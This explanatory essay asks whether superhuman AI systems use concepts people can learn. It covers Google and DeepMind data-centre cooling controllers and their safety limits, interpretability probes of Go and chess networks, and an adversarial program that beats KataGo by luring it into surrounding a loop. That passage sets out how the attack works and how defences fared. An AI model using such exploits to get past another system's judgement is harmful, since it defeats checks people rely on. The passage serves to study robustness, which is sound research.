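A rule that always sets the water to 22 °C is right on the warm day but wastes 27 kW on the cool one. An engineer could fix this by setting the water 4 °C above the wet-bulb temperature, but 4 °C is the best gap only while the other numbers stay the same. The best gap is the square root of 80 divided by the extra kilowatts the compressor uses per degree, so √(80/5) = 4 °C. If fewer servers are busy and the compressor uses only 2.5 kW more per degree, the best gap is about 5.7 °C. A second tower or a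 dirty heat exchanger would change it again. None of these relations is hard to understand, but a rule that accounted for all of them at once would be very hard to write.

### Google's record from 2014 to 2018

Google's first system only made predictions. Jim Gao, an engineer on the data-centre team, started it as a side project, according to Kava's *Better data centers through machine learning* (2014). Gao's white paper, *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, describes a small neural network that estimates power usage effectiveness (PUE) from 19 inputs. These include the servers' power use, the numbers of pumps, chillers and towers running, several temperature settings, and weather conditions such as wind direction. Gao used about 184,000 readings, taken five minutes apart over roughly two years, and set aside 30% for validation and testing.

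The network's predictions were off by 0.004 on average. Gao notes that this is an error of 0.4% for a PUE of 1.1, but it is about 4% of the 0.1 that is overhead, the only part a cooling plant can reduce. Gao also shuffled the readings before dividing them, so the training set usually included readings taken a few minutes before or after a given test reading. The result is therefore good evidence that the network could interpolate within the conditions it was trained on, but weaker evidence that it could predict PUE in unfamiliar weather.

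To find out what the network had learned, Gao changed one input at a time and held the rest constant. The resulting curves matched engineering knowledge. For example, predicted PUE fell when more cooling towers shared the same load. The power a fan needs rises with the cube of its speed, so two fans at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed but use a quarter of the power. The network also predicted that raising the water temperature settings by 3 °F would cut PUE by about 0.005. Google tried this for three weeks and found roughly that reduction when the towers were working without chillers.

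This kind of sensitivity analysis needs no knowledge of the network's internal features. It works well here because every input has a name and a unit. But each curve shows the effect of changing one setting while the others stay fixed, and the reason for using a network was that the settings interact. Nineteen inputs form 171 pairs, and interactions can also involve three or more inputs. Gao also warned that different sets of weights can fit the data equally well, so the weights of any one network may not reflect how the plant works.

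By 2016 Google was working with DeepMind, its AI laboratory, on a system that recommended settings. One group of neural networks predicted future PUE, and two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could reject settings likely to exceed the plant's limits. Operators reviewed the recommendations and carried them out. Evans and Gao report a cut of "up to 40 percent" in the energy used for cooling, but elsewhere in the same post they write that the system consistently achieved 40%. Their published evidence is a graph of one day on which PUE fell when the recommendations were switched on and rose when they were switched off.

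The 40% cut applies only to cooling energy. Evans and Gao equate it to a 15% cut in the whole overhead, which includes electrical losses. At a PUE of 1.12, Google's average in 2013, the overhead would fall from 0.12 to about 0.10 and the site's total consumption would fall by 1.6%, which is still a lot of electricity at Google's scale.

The operators found the recommendations laborious to carry out and asked for a system that would act on its own. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes that system. Every five minutes, the controller collected readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how many combinations of settings would affect energy use, and sent the best permitted combination to the plant. Compared with the record before AI control, energy use per unit of cooling was 12% lower at launch and about 30% lower nine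 months later, while the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the extra data. That is plausible, but a comparison with past performance cannot separate the effect of the data from changes in weather or equipment.

Google built in eight safety mechanisms. The controller estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded the low-confidence ones. It then checked the chosen settings against limits the operators had defined, and the plant's local control system checked them again against its own limits. If the controller broke a limit anyway, monitoring software moved the plant smoothly to a neutral state, with the old rules as a backup. Operators could take over at any time. Google also confined the controller to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, accepting smaller energy savings.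 None of these mechanisms requires anyone to understand the networks.

### The winter water

Gamble and Gao describe one discovery by the autonomous controller that surprised the operators. Dan Fuenffinger, an operator who worked closely with it, said it had learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling inside the data centre. The operators had not been doing this, but once they saw it, one of them could explain it in a sentence any engineer would understand.

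The sentence leaves out how cold the water was, what the weather was, and which equipment used less energy as a result. In 2014 Gao had advised the opposite, making the water warmer to save fan power, and he had confirmed that saving when the chillers were off, as one would expect in winter. The two findings may come from different sites, or colder water may have saved more energy on the server floor than it added in the towers. Fuenffinger's remark is too short to settle the question. People therefore learned the idea from the controller, but nothing published shows that they learned when and how far to apply it, and much of the saving presumably depends on that.

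Engineers were also familiar with the idea. Gao's paper had already described using outside conditions instead of chillers for cooling as common in large data centres. The operators had missed a chance to use something they knew about. The same is true of a lesson they took from the earlier recommendation system, which was to spread the cooling load over more equipment rather than less. Gao's fan calculation shows why that can save power.

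A better-documented case comes from Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, who tested a learned controller on a university campus and in a complex of shops and flats. The existing rules held the condenser water at a fixed temperature setting. The learned controller generally set the water colder, so the towers used more power, but the chillers used less and the plant's total power use was lower. The team compared only a few moments, with similar weather, load and numbers of chillers running. This is the same trade-off as in the invented example above, and Luo and colleagues explain it in much the same way.

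They also found a stranger pattern in one plant, where a sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the main sensor for the water supply, although the two should have agreed. The supply water was not supposed to exceed 45 °F. The controller set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced water at 45 °F by the main sensor and saved energy. To an operator who checked only the chiller setting, this would have looked like a breach of the limit. The mismatch between the sensors, which nobody had built into the rules, explains the choice without any new concept.

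### What anyone has published about the controller's internals

There appears to be no published analysis of what the networks in Google's controller compute internally. In 2016, Evans and Gao promised a publication on their method. Evans's 2020 patent, *Optimizing data center controls using neural networks*, describes a design in which several models score each candidate set of settings, but it doesn't describe what the trained networks learned. It is also unclear whether the system uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) declines to count it as confirmed unless a public primary source establishes it.

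The nearest substitute is the system Luo and colleagues built, which they say uses a core algorithm similar to Google's. Every five minutes it generates up to 100,000 permitted combinations of 12 settings. Ten small networks predict the energy each combination would use over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 quantities that must stay within limits. The controller drops any combination likely to break a limit and usually picks the remaining one with the lowest μ + σ, where μ is the average of the ten energy predictions and σ is how much they disagree. About 5% of the time it tries a promising but uncertain combination instead, to gather data.

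Early versions of the networks predicted energy use well, but their predictions hardly changed when the team changed the settings. The old rules had kept many settings constant, so the networks could make good predictions on past data from weather and load alone, and the fault did not show up in ordinary accuracy figures. A controller using these networks would have had little basis for choosing settings.

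The team caught this by writing tests from engineering knowledge. In their data, two chillers used more energy than one at a load of 200 tons (a unit of cooling) but less at 800 tons. They assembled a few dozen such relations, changed one setting at a time in the model, and compared the predicted change with the expected one. The average score on these tests became their main criterion for deploying a new model, even when a better score came with a larger prediction error.

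Tests like these detect when a network lacks something engineers know, but they have an obvious limit for a system meant to outperform people. A network that departed from an expected relation because it had learned a better one would score worse. Luo and colleagues discovered the colder water and the miscalibrated sensor another way, by comparing the controller's choices with what the old rules would have done and looking for a reason for the difference.

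### How much a simple model can do

If superhuman cooling required concepts that people lack, a transparent model built from familiar quantities should struggle to beat existing controls. In 2018 Lazic, Lu and colleagues, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, tested such a model on a large Google data centre. They controlled the fans and water valves of dozens of air-handling units on the server floor. Their model of how the floor behaves is linear:

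x[t] = A₁x[t−1] + … + A₅x[t−5] + B₁u[t−1] + … + B₅u[t−5] + Cd[t−1]

Here x lists the temperatures and air pressures, u the fan speeds and valve openings, and d the conditions the controller cannot change, such as the servers' power use. Each time step is 30 seconds. The matrices A, B and C contain plain coefficients, such as how much one fan's speed affects the pressure in a nearby aisle a minute later. The team learned them from about three hours of small random changes to the controls. A model trained on a week of ordinary operation, with 56 times as much data, controlled the floor less efficiently because the existing controllers had varied the settings too little to show what each setting did.

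Anyone can read a coefficient in this model, but the controller's choices are harder to follow because it optimises about 1,200 numbers together every 30 seconds. A person could understand every part of the controller and still be unable to do this. Lazic and colleagues estimate that the controller could save about 9% of the cost of cooling the server floor, largely by coordinating units that had previously worked independently and running slightly closer to the temperature limit.

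The comparison is limited because the trials lasted only about a day for each version, and the old controllers did better when the load was light and the incoming water was cool. More importantly, controlling the server floor is a different problem from controlling the chiller plant, where the effects of fan speed and load are strongly nonlinear. Lazic and colleagues left open whether a neural network would do better even on the server floor. Their result shows that a controller can beat existing practice without using unfamiliar concepts, but it doesn't show that Google's neural controller used none.

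*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) argues for a similarly transparent approach, in which a standard optimisation method searches a physics-based simulation of the plant. Engineers can then trace a recommendation to equations they wrote.

### Explaining learned controllers

Operators have practical reasons to want explanations. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) notes that facility managers are legally responsible for safety and will disable a system they don't trust. In *The intelligent loop*, Talib (2025) recommends giving them decision trees or SHAP values, which divide a model's output into a contribution from each input. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) applies SHAP to a learned controller for industrial compressed air. Engineers can plot the contributions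 to check whether the controller responds to inputs such as pressure in a way that makes physical sense. Like Gao's curves, these methods relate named inputs to outputs and don't examine the model's internal features.

In *LC-Opt*, Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025) tried to convert a whole controller into readable form. They trained neural networks to control a simulation of the liquid cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. They then trained a decision tree, a long series of yes-or-no questions about the sensor readings, to copy the network that controlled the cooling towers. The first questions in the tree are mostly about the wet-bulb temperature, followed by the temperature of the water leaving the tower. An engineer would expect this, since the gap between the two largely determines how hard a tower has to work. The rules that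 the network was compared with also used that gap, with a target of 3.5 °C.

The broad outline of the strategy is familiar, but the tree is not a simple explanation. It is up to 17 questions deep and has 848 possible endings, while the network it imitates has only 9,610 weights. It also performed worse than the network. Its settings differed from the network's by only 0.12 °C on average, yet it scored 370 on the training objective against the network's 397. The rules scored about 360 in another of the paper's experiments, so if the scores are comparable, the tree kept roughly a quarter of the network's advantage over the rules. For the valves and coolant supply of the server cabinets, the trees scored slightly below the rules. Naug and colleagues conclude that trees match the networks' performance, which seems too generous. The readable part of the strategy was largely what engineers already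 knew, and much of the gain came from small adjustments that the tree did not reproduce.

They also trained language models to imitate the controller and explain its actions in words. In one example, the explanation attributed a warmer coolant setting to moderate temperatures in the cabinet and also mentioned the social benefits of saving energy. A human expert agreed about the temperature but noted that the model had not explained the other settings or why the coolant was divided as it was among three branches. The expert preferred a second example, which covered all three branches and proposed an improvement. Both explanations came from a language model trained on the controller's behaviour, so they could make engineering sense without accurately describing how the original network reached its decisions.

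### Comparing the savings

The headline figures make it seem easier than it is to establish how far any of these systems outperforms people. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (August 2026) cautions that reported savings are not always directly comparable and may be a poor guide to what operators would save at their own sites.

| System | What fell | Compared with | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
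| Google recommendations (Evans and Gao) | Energy used for cooling | Same site with recommendations off | Up to 40% |
| Google autonomous controller (Gamble and Gao) | Energy per unit of cooling | Record before AI control | About 30% |
| Linear model (Lazic and colleagues) | Cost of cooling the server floor | Existing local controllers | About 9% |
| Two commercial sites (Luo and colleagues) | Energy used by the chiller plant | Improved rules, on alternate days | 9% and 13% |

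The studies that describe their comparisons in most detail report the smallest savings. Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the controller and the rules for three months at each site, left out the two hours after every switch, and compared only hours with similar weather and load. Engineers had also tuned the rules beforehand, which made them harder to improve on than the rules in an average building. Google's larger figures may be accurate for its own plants, but there is less public evidence for them. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review from September, finds that evidence from real deployments still lags behind the sophistication of the algorithms.

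Every row compares the AI with automatic controls that people designed, not with a person choosing settings. An expert with unlimited time to study one afternoon's readings might also find the colder water. But nobody could do that analysis every five minutes, so these controllers still count as superhuman for the purpose of running a plant.

### Why people underperform at cooling

The evidence points to the first of the four reasons, too many variables and too little time. The sensor that read 2 °F high is a mild case of a faint signal, since people could see the discrepancy in the data once they looked. Search also contributes, because the system picks the best-scoring of up to 100,000 settings. But it compares many options over few steps, whereas a chess program searches long sequences of moves. An engineer can compare the chosen setting with the one the rules would have given and ask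 what the difference achieves.

The published record contains no evidence of a concept that people could not form, but it would look much the same if there were one, because company blogs and paper appendices include only the strategies that somebody noticed and could put into words. If part of Google's 30% saving came from a pattern no operator could describe, the published results would show it only as lower energy use. The case therefore shows that a system can outperform people using ideas they readily understand, but not that all its ideas are that easy to understand.

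In data-centre cooling, researchers could test more directly than in most fields whether a network relies on concepts unfamiliar to engineers. The networks Luo and colleagues used have only a few layers of 128 neurons, and sensors supply the labels for many of the concepts an engineer would look for. For example, researchers could train a probe for the gap between water and wet-bulb temperature without labelling any data by hand. If such familiar quantities accounted for nearly all of the network's performance, unfamiliar ones could contribute little.

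## Go: moves and board patterns people had not played

Researchers can compare a Go program with a detailed record of what people already know. Go players have named board patterns for centuries and annotated huge numbers of games, whereas cooling engineers have little reason to name every pattern they notice in their sensor readings.

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, they capture the group and remove it from the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move. A group that surrounds two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is permanently safe because the opponent would have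 to fill both at once. Much of the skill in Go is judging which groups will survive and which part of the board matters most.

### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), experts in computer games had expected programs to need at least ten more years to reach even grandmaster level.

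On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo, playing Black, put a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth line. This move, called a shoulder hit, was a well-known way to press a stone towards the edge, but people normally used it against stones on the third line. Pressing from the fifth line lets White build territory along the fourth, and players had learned that this was too much to give away for influence over the centre, so commentators wondered at first whether the move was a mistake. DeepMind estimated that the chance of a human player choosing it was about 1 in 10,000.

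In a talk described in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), the interpretability researcher Been Kim pictured two overlapping regions, one for what people can represent and one for what machines can, and placed move 37 in the part that only machines can represent. Kim also said that the move had expanded what Go players know. Both statements can be true only if people can learn some of what lies in the machine-only part. Fazi's *Beyond Human* (2020) makes the stronger claim that some programs work with abstractions for which people currently have no adequate representation. Its main example is AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned entirely from self-play.

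Move 37 is weak evidence for either view. Players already knew about shoulder hits, territory and influence. They also had a rule about how much territory to give up for influence, and AlphaGo's evaluation conflicted with it. Either an unnamed pattern or a deep search could explain the conflict. Outside researchers cannot find out which, because DeepMind never released AlphaGo's networks.

Most of what researchers know about the insides of Go programs comes from open-source ones. Researchers have usually studied the network without the search, and the network alone may not be superhuman. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo, the strongest open program, plays about as well as a top-100 European player when it does not search. When it examines 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than any person. Researchers who study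 the network alone are therefore studying a strong player that was trained to predict the choices of a superhuman one.

### Go terms inside the networks

*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) tested whether probes could find ordinary Go terms in two policy networks. One had learned by imitating 228,000 games and played at the level of a good amateur. The other came from ELF OpenGo, a superhuman program that learned by self-play.

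The researchers took labels from 10,000 games that volunteers had reviewed in English, move by move, for a teaching website. They focused on the 9,524 games played on full-sized boards, which had about 458,000 comments. For each of 30 common Go terms, they used a probe to predict from the network's activations whether the comment on a position mentioned the term. They also wrote rules to detect walls, cuts, eyes and ladders directly from the stones.

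Each score below is the chance that a probe ranks a random position with the label above a random position without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Term or pattern | Meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard local sequence of moves | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | Repeated capture and recapture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
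| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Four patterns detected by rules (average) | | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Many of the lower scores probably reflect gaps in the labels, since reviewers seldom mention an eye that everyone can see. High scores can also be misleading. The control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, above most of the Go terms, presumably because it tends to appear in comments on certain kinds of position.

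Most human Go terms were slightly easier to detect in the self-play network, which learned without human games, than in the other network, and the two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97. The results showed no sign that learning without human games leads a network to alien concepts, or that familiar concepts fade as a network moves from amateur to superhuman play. The comparison is rough because the networks differed in design and the self-play network also received the recent history of the game, which may help with ko. Like all probes, these could find only what the researchers were looking for, in this case terms that players already use.

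A successful probe also does not show that the program uses a concept well. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) describes earlier work on a program for Hex, another board game. Its network contained information about which points were strategically irrelevant, but the program still played on them.

### How Leela Zero reads a ladder

In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du (2023) tried to find the parts of Leela Zero, an open-source replication of AlphaGo Zero, that produce one particular judgement. The network has 40 layers, each with 256 channels. A channel is a grid of activations, one for each point on the board.

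The judgement concerned ladders, one of the first tactics beginners learn. The attacker reduces a group to one liberty, the defender extends it to gain a second, and the attacker reduces it to one again. The stones zigzag diagonally across the board until they reach the edge, where the defender loses the whole group. But if the defender already has a stone in the path, called a ladder breaker, the group can connect to it and escape.

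Du made 50 pairs of positions, each with one version that contained a breaker and one that did not. Leela Zero's policy network typically gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. Du then ran the network on the boards without breakers, but replaced some of its activations with those from the matching boards with breakers. If p is the resulting probability of the ladder move, the effect of the replacement is

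(log p − log p_without) / (log p_with − log p_without)

An effect of 0% means the replaced activations made no difference, and 100% means the network behaved as if the breaker were there. Replacing just channel 118 in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%, equivalent to lowering the probability from 39.7% to about 6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%. Information can spread only two points per layer in each direction, so channel 118 responded to the breaker about as early as the network's design allowed.

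It was much harder to explain where channel 118 gets its values. Du identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that contributed, but together they reproduced only about 40% of its effect. The channel also behaved almost identically when Du moved a stone to remove the ladder, so it seems to indicate a stone in the way, while other parts of the network detect the ladder itself. The network appears to have similar channels for ladders running in the other three diagonal directions, although the direction makes no difference to a player.

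This analysis was difficult because the network spreads even a simple judgement across many small contributions. Unfamiliar concepts can't explain the difficulty, since any beginner can understand a ladder.

Du had more success with the option to pass, which a player uses when no move is worth making. By reading the weights, Du found that the network calculates the probability of passing mainly from activations along the top edge of the board, with a smaller contribution from the third row from the bottom. Du predicted that one of four rotations of a certain position would make Leela Zero more likely to pass, and the probability turned out to be two to three times as high as in the other rotations. Knowledge of Go would not have led anyone to expect this, because rotating a position should make no difference to play.

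### Splitting an evaluation into combinations of stones

Neither Du nor Tomlin and colleagues set out to find new Go ideas. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, did, and hoped to teach them to people. They measured how the estimates of KataGo's value network changed when they removed stones from the board. If p is White's estimated chance of winning, White's advantage is v = log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when the game is even. The effect of a combination of stones S is

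I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty one, and v(T) is the advantage when only the stones in T remain. In other words, the effect of a combination is whatever its stones and the smaller combinations within it do not already explain.

Here is an invented example with two white stones, A and B, and a black stone, C.

| Stones left on the board | White's chance | Advantage v | Effect of the combination |
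|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | – |
| A | 60% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 57% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 38% | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 82% | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| A and C | 48% | −0.1 | 0 |
| B and C | 45% | −0.2 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 55% | 0.2 | −0.8 |

Separately, A and B are worth 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 0.7. Together they are worth 1.5, so the pair adds 0.8, as it might if the stones protected each other. With all three stones on the board, the effects of the single stones and pairs add up to 1.0, but White's advantage is only 0.2, so the combination of all three must contribute −0.8. This cancels the pair's gain. A Go player would probably say that C cuts A off from B.

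Zhou and colleagues also allowed for effects that appear when any one of several stones is present, such as when any of three stones would break a ladder. They scored a smaller set of stones that recurs in many combinations by giving it a share of each combination's effect, equal to the fraction of that combination's stones in the set. In the example, the pair A and B receives all of its own 0.8 and two-thirds of the −0.8, for a total of about 0.27.

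The number of boards to evaluate doubles with each stone analysed, so the team analysed only ten stones in each position, which took 1,024 boards, and left the others in place. Explaining the evaluation of one position still usually took 100 to 250 combinations of stones. That was too many to teach, so the team chose 50 recurring combinations with guidance from professional players and asked the professionals how they interpreted the scores.

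Some scores matched what the professional players knew. In one position, adding a certain white stone to a set made the set worth less to White, and the professionals agreed that the stone was a wasted move. Other scores puzzled them. For example, they could not see why one set of three stones favoured White by 1.00 while another set that shared two of those stones favoured Black by 1.15.

A puzzling score might reveal a machine concept, but it could also be a product of the method. Removing stones creates boards that never occur in a game, and the network's estimates for them may mean little. Zhou and colleagues found that the estimates levelled off when one colour had many more stones, and they corrected for this. They did not test whether players who studied the results became better at judging new positions. The method also uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it does not show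 how the network computes the effects.

### What players have learned from programs

In 2019, a commenter on Hubinger's post asked Olah about the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Olah hoped that people could learn its abstractions with effort. He also guessed that it must have some that human players neither have nor anticipate, though he called this wild speculation.

About a year later, Filan wrote in his review of the post that Go programs had changed how people play. Players had revised their opinions of many corner sequences, and they could review games more easily because the programs estimated the winning chances after each move. But Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking inside the networks. Nobody seemed to know whether the networks used the mathematical theory of the late endgame, though this would be unusually easy to check because the late endgame is the one part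 of Go that people have worked out precisely.

Filan's observation still appears to hold in late 2026. Du traced a tactic that beginners know, and Tomlin and colleagues' probes could find only concepts that players already had terms for. Zhou and colleagues came closest, but their most interesting results remained unexplained. Chess research has gone further, with grandmasters learning from concepts that researchers extracted from AlphaZero. Researchers have studied Go networks much less, so the lack of discoveries may be only weak evidence of how learnable the networks' concepts are.

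People have learned a lot from the moves themselves. A well-known example is an early invasion of a corner where the opponent already has a stone. Teachers used to discourage it because the invader gains a small territory while the opponent builds a strong wall facing the centre. Professionals adopted the invasion after programs played it repeatedly. Like move 37, it required players to value something they already understood differently.

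Shin and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the winning chances after each human move with those after the program's own choice. Human decisions improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and such moves became associated with better decisions. Marc Lanctot, one of AlphaGo's developers, describes his delight at this result in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). The improvement does not show how much players understood, because someone who memorises a program's opening moves will also score better.

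Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked for a broader change in style. They estimated how strongly the groups and disputed areas in a position depend on one another. To do this, they repeatedly added a stone at random and recorded how KataGo's predictions of who would control each part of the board changed. They assigned strong links to parts whose predictions changed together, especially if the parts were close. They then combined the links into a single measure of tension, which is high when one move can affect many parts of the board.

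Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled above its earlier level. Since 2016, the tension in professionals' games has been close to that in Leela Zero's. Professionals still make more mistakes as fights accumulate, whereas the programs' error rates seem to stay low, so people may have started playing complicated positions without fully learning to handle them.

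The paper's title gives AI more credit than the timing supports. The rise began eight years before AlphaGo's victory, when programs had reached only strong amateur level and professionals could learn little from them. Cerioli and colleagues note that the rise began at the same time as advances in search programs, but something else probably contributed.

Programs that explain their moves in words might help players understand them. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) presents LoGos, a language model that recommends Go moves and gives reasons. In one example, its move would usually count as cutting Black's stones apart and punishing Black for overreaching. LoGos instead wrote that the move neutralised Black's attack and gave White a solid base. That explanation left out the point of the move, though it was not exactly wrong. The training did not reward correct use of Go terms, so a good move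 from LoGos may come with a poor explanation.

### The groups KataGo misjudges

Wang and colleagues trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first learned to make KataGo pass too early when KataGo played without search. After the team blocked this trick and trained the adversary again, it found a much more serious weakness.

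The adversary first plays badly and lets KataGo build a large lead. It leaves a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a chain of stones that eventually forms a loop. Over a hundred or more moves, the adversary surrounds the loop from outside and removes its liberties. In one game the team analysed, KataGo could have saved the loop until move 189 with a simple move that someone who had played for a few months might have found. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of such a game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

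The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million. Amateurs easily beat the adversary, so it did not win through general strength. An expert player on the team learned the method from the game records and used it unaided to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The expert also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

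In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested several defences. One came from KataGo's developer, David Wu, who had added loop positions to the program's training. The team also trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, and built a new program around a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, whose layers each combine information from neighbouring points.

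| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on loop positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with further positions added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row involves an adversary trained or adapted for that program. The defences worked well against attacks already used against the programs, but new versions with differently shaped loops succeeded. These variations look similar to a person and are about equally easy to defend against. The team also found an unrelated attack in which the December 2023 version of KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

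### Whether inspection would have found the flaw

Once they knew about the loops, Wang and colleagues looked inside KataGo. They made pairs of positions in which a tiny change, such as swapping the colour of one stone, opened or closed a loop without affecting the safety of any group or the best next move. KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels changed across the whole board. The same channels differed between KataGo and a version trained against the attack, and they did not stand out when the altered stone did not affect a loop. The error may start earlier, since the two versions began to differ clearly around layer 21.

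So the flaw leaves a visible trace, but the team found that trace by comparing positions chosen to differ in exactly the relevant way. They had not known loops were a problem until the adversary exploited them.

A probe would probably have given false reassurance. KataGo receives the number of liberties of each group as part of its input, so a probe for liberties should succeed easily. Loops are also rare in ordinary games, so a test on such games could produce an excellent average score while missing every failure. A sparse autoencoder might have found a feature connected with loops, but only if its training positions included enough loops and somebody recognised what those positions had in common.

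A full account of how KataGo judges a group's safety would have had a better chance of revealing this flaw. Wu hypothesizes that the network passes information about liberties along a chain of stones, and that when the chain forms a loop, the information goes round again and the network counts the same liberties repeatedly. Anyone who had worked out such a procedure might well have asked what it does on a loop.

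Nobody has confirmed this mechanism. The vision transformer's failure suggests that a convolutional network's reliance on neighbouring points is not the cause, or at least not the whole cause. A commenter on Du's post, apparently Wu, suspected that networks make the same error with eyes and recommended studying those first, because a network needs to count only to two to conclude that a group is safe, whereas the importance of liberties depends on the surrounding fight. The commenter expected networks to use rules of thumb that usually work to track something vaguer than the literal number of liberties, closer to the number of moves a capture would actually take. If so, there may be no clear procedure in which researchers could spot a missing step.

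Tseng and colleagues conclude that the best Go programs "fail to represent" loops. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because some of KataGo's channels respond very differently when a loop closes. The network may be registering the loop, or the change may just result from counting twice. In either case, people already had the concept they needed to correct a superhuman program, and understanding it took no unusual skill. But they had no reason to look at loops until an adversary that could not beat an amateur provided one.

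## Chess: concepts taken from a machine and taught to grandmasters

Researchers tried to teach grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017. AlphaZero learned chess entirely from self-play and chooses its moves by combining a policy and value network with tree search. Much of the later research has used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows the same design.

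Elo ratings measure playing strength, and the best human players are rated around 2,800. Material is the total value of a side's pieces, on a rough scale where a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. A player who sacrifices gives up material for another advantage, such as an attack on the enemy king.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for concepts that chess players already have. They got their labels from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose designers had written rules to score such things as king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They also wrote 116 simpler tests, such as whether a side can capture the enemy queen. For each concept with a numerical score, they trained a probe on up to 100,000 positions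 from human games by minimising

(1/N) Σ (w · z + b − c)² + λ‖w‖₁

Here z is the list of 16,384 activations in one layer, c is the concept's score, and w and b are the numbers the probe learns. The last term pushes most of the weights in w to zero, so the probe uses only a small part of the layer. The team also applied a small penalty to b. They measured success with r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. They trained separate probes for each of the 20 layers, at many points during AlphaZero's million training steps.

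Probes began to detect many concepts at around 32,000 training steps, when AlphaZero was also starting to play sensible openings. From 64,000 steps on, probes in the middle of the network predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position with an r² above 0.75. Probes for whether the opponent threatened immediate checkmate improved from layer to layer, which suggests that the network computes at least one move ahead even without search.

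The team then tried to predict the value network's output from human concepts. Material began to matter at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000 or later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, studied games between different versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results, and his conclusions fit them well. He thought the version from 16,000 steps lost because it misjudged material, and that later versions differed mainly in how well they handled attacks on the king.

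This study comes close to a direct test of Olah's curve, because it follows one system from random play to superhuman strength. If alien concepts had replaced human ones, the probes' scores should eventually have fallen. Most of the concepts the team highlights became readable and stayed that way. But Stockfish's adjustment for unequal combinations of pieces became harder to read in the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. AlphaZero may value such combinations differently, or it may use the information early and then discard it.

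With an r² of 0.75, the probes also left a quarter of the variation in Stockfish's score unexplained. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions with the largest errors, and in all 12 where the probe predicted too high a score for White, White could capture Black's queen. Many of these positions came from the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's scoring rules can ignore a pending capture because its search plays exchanges out to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the next capture into account. These errors came from how each program divides the work between evaluation and search, rather than from a difference in chess understanding.

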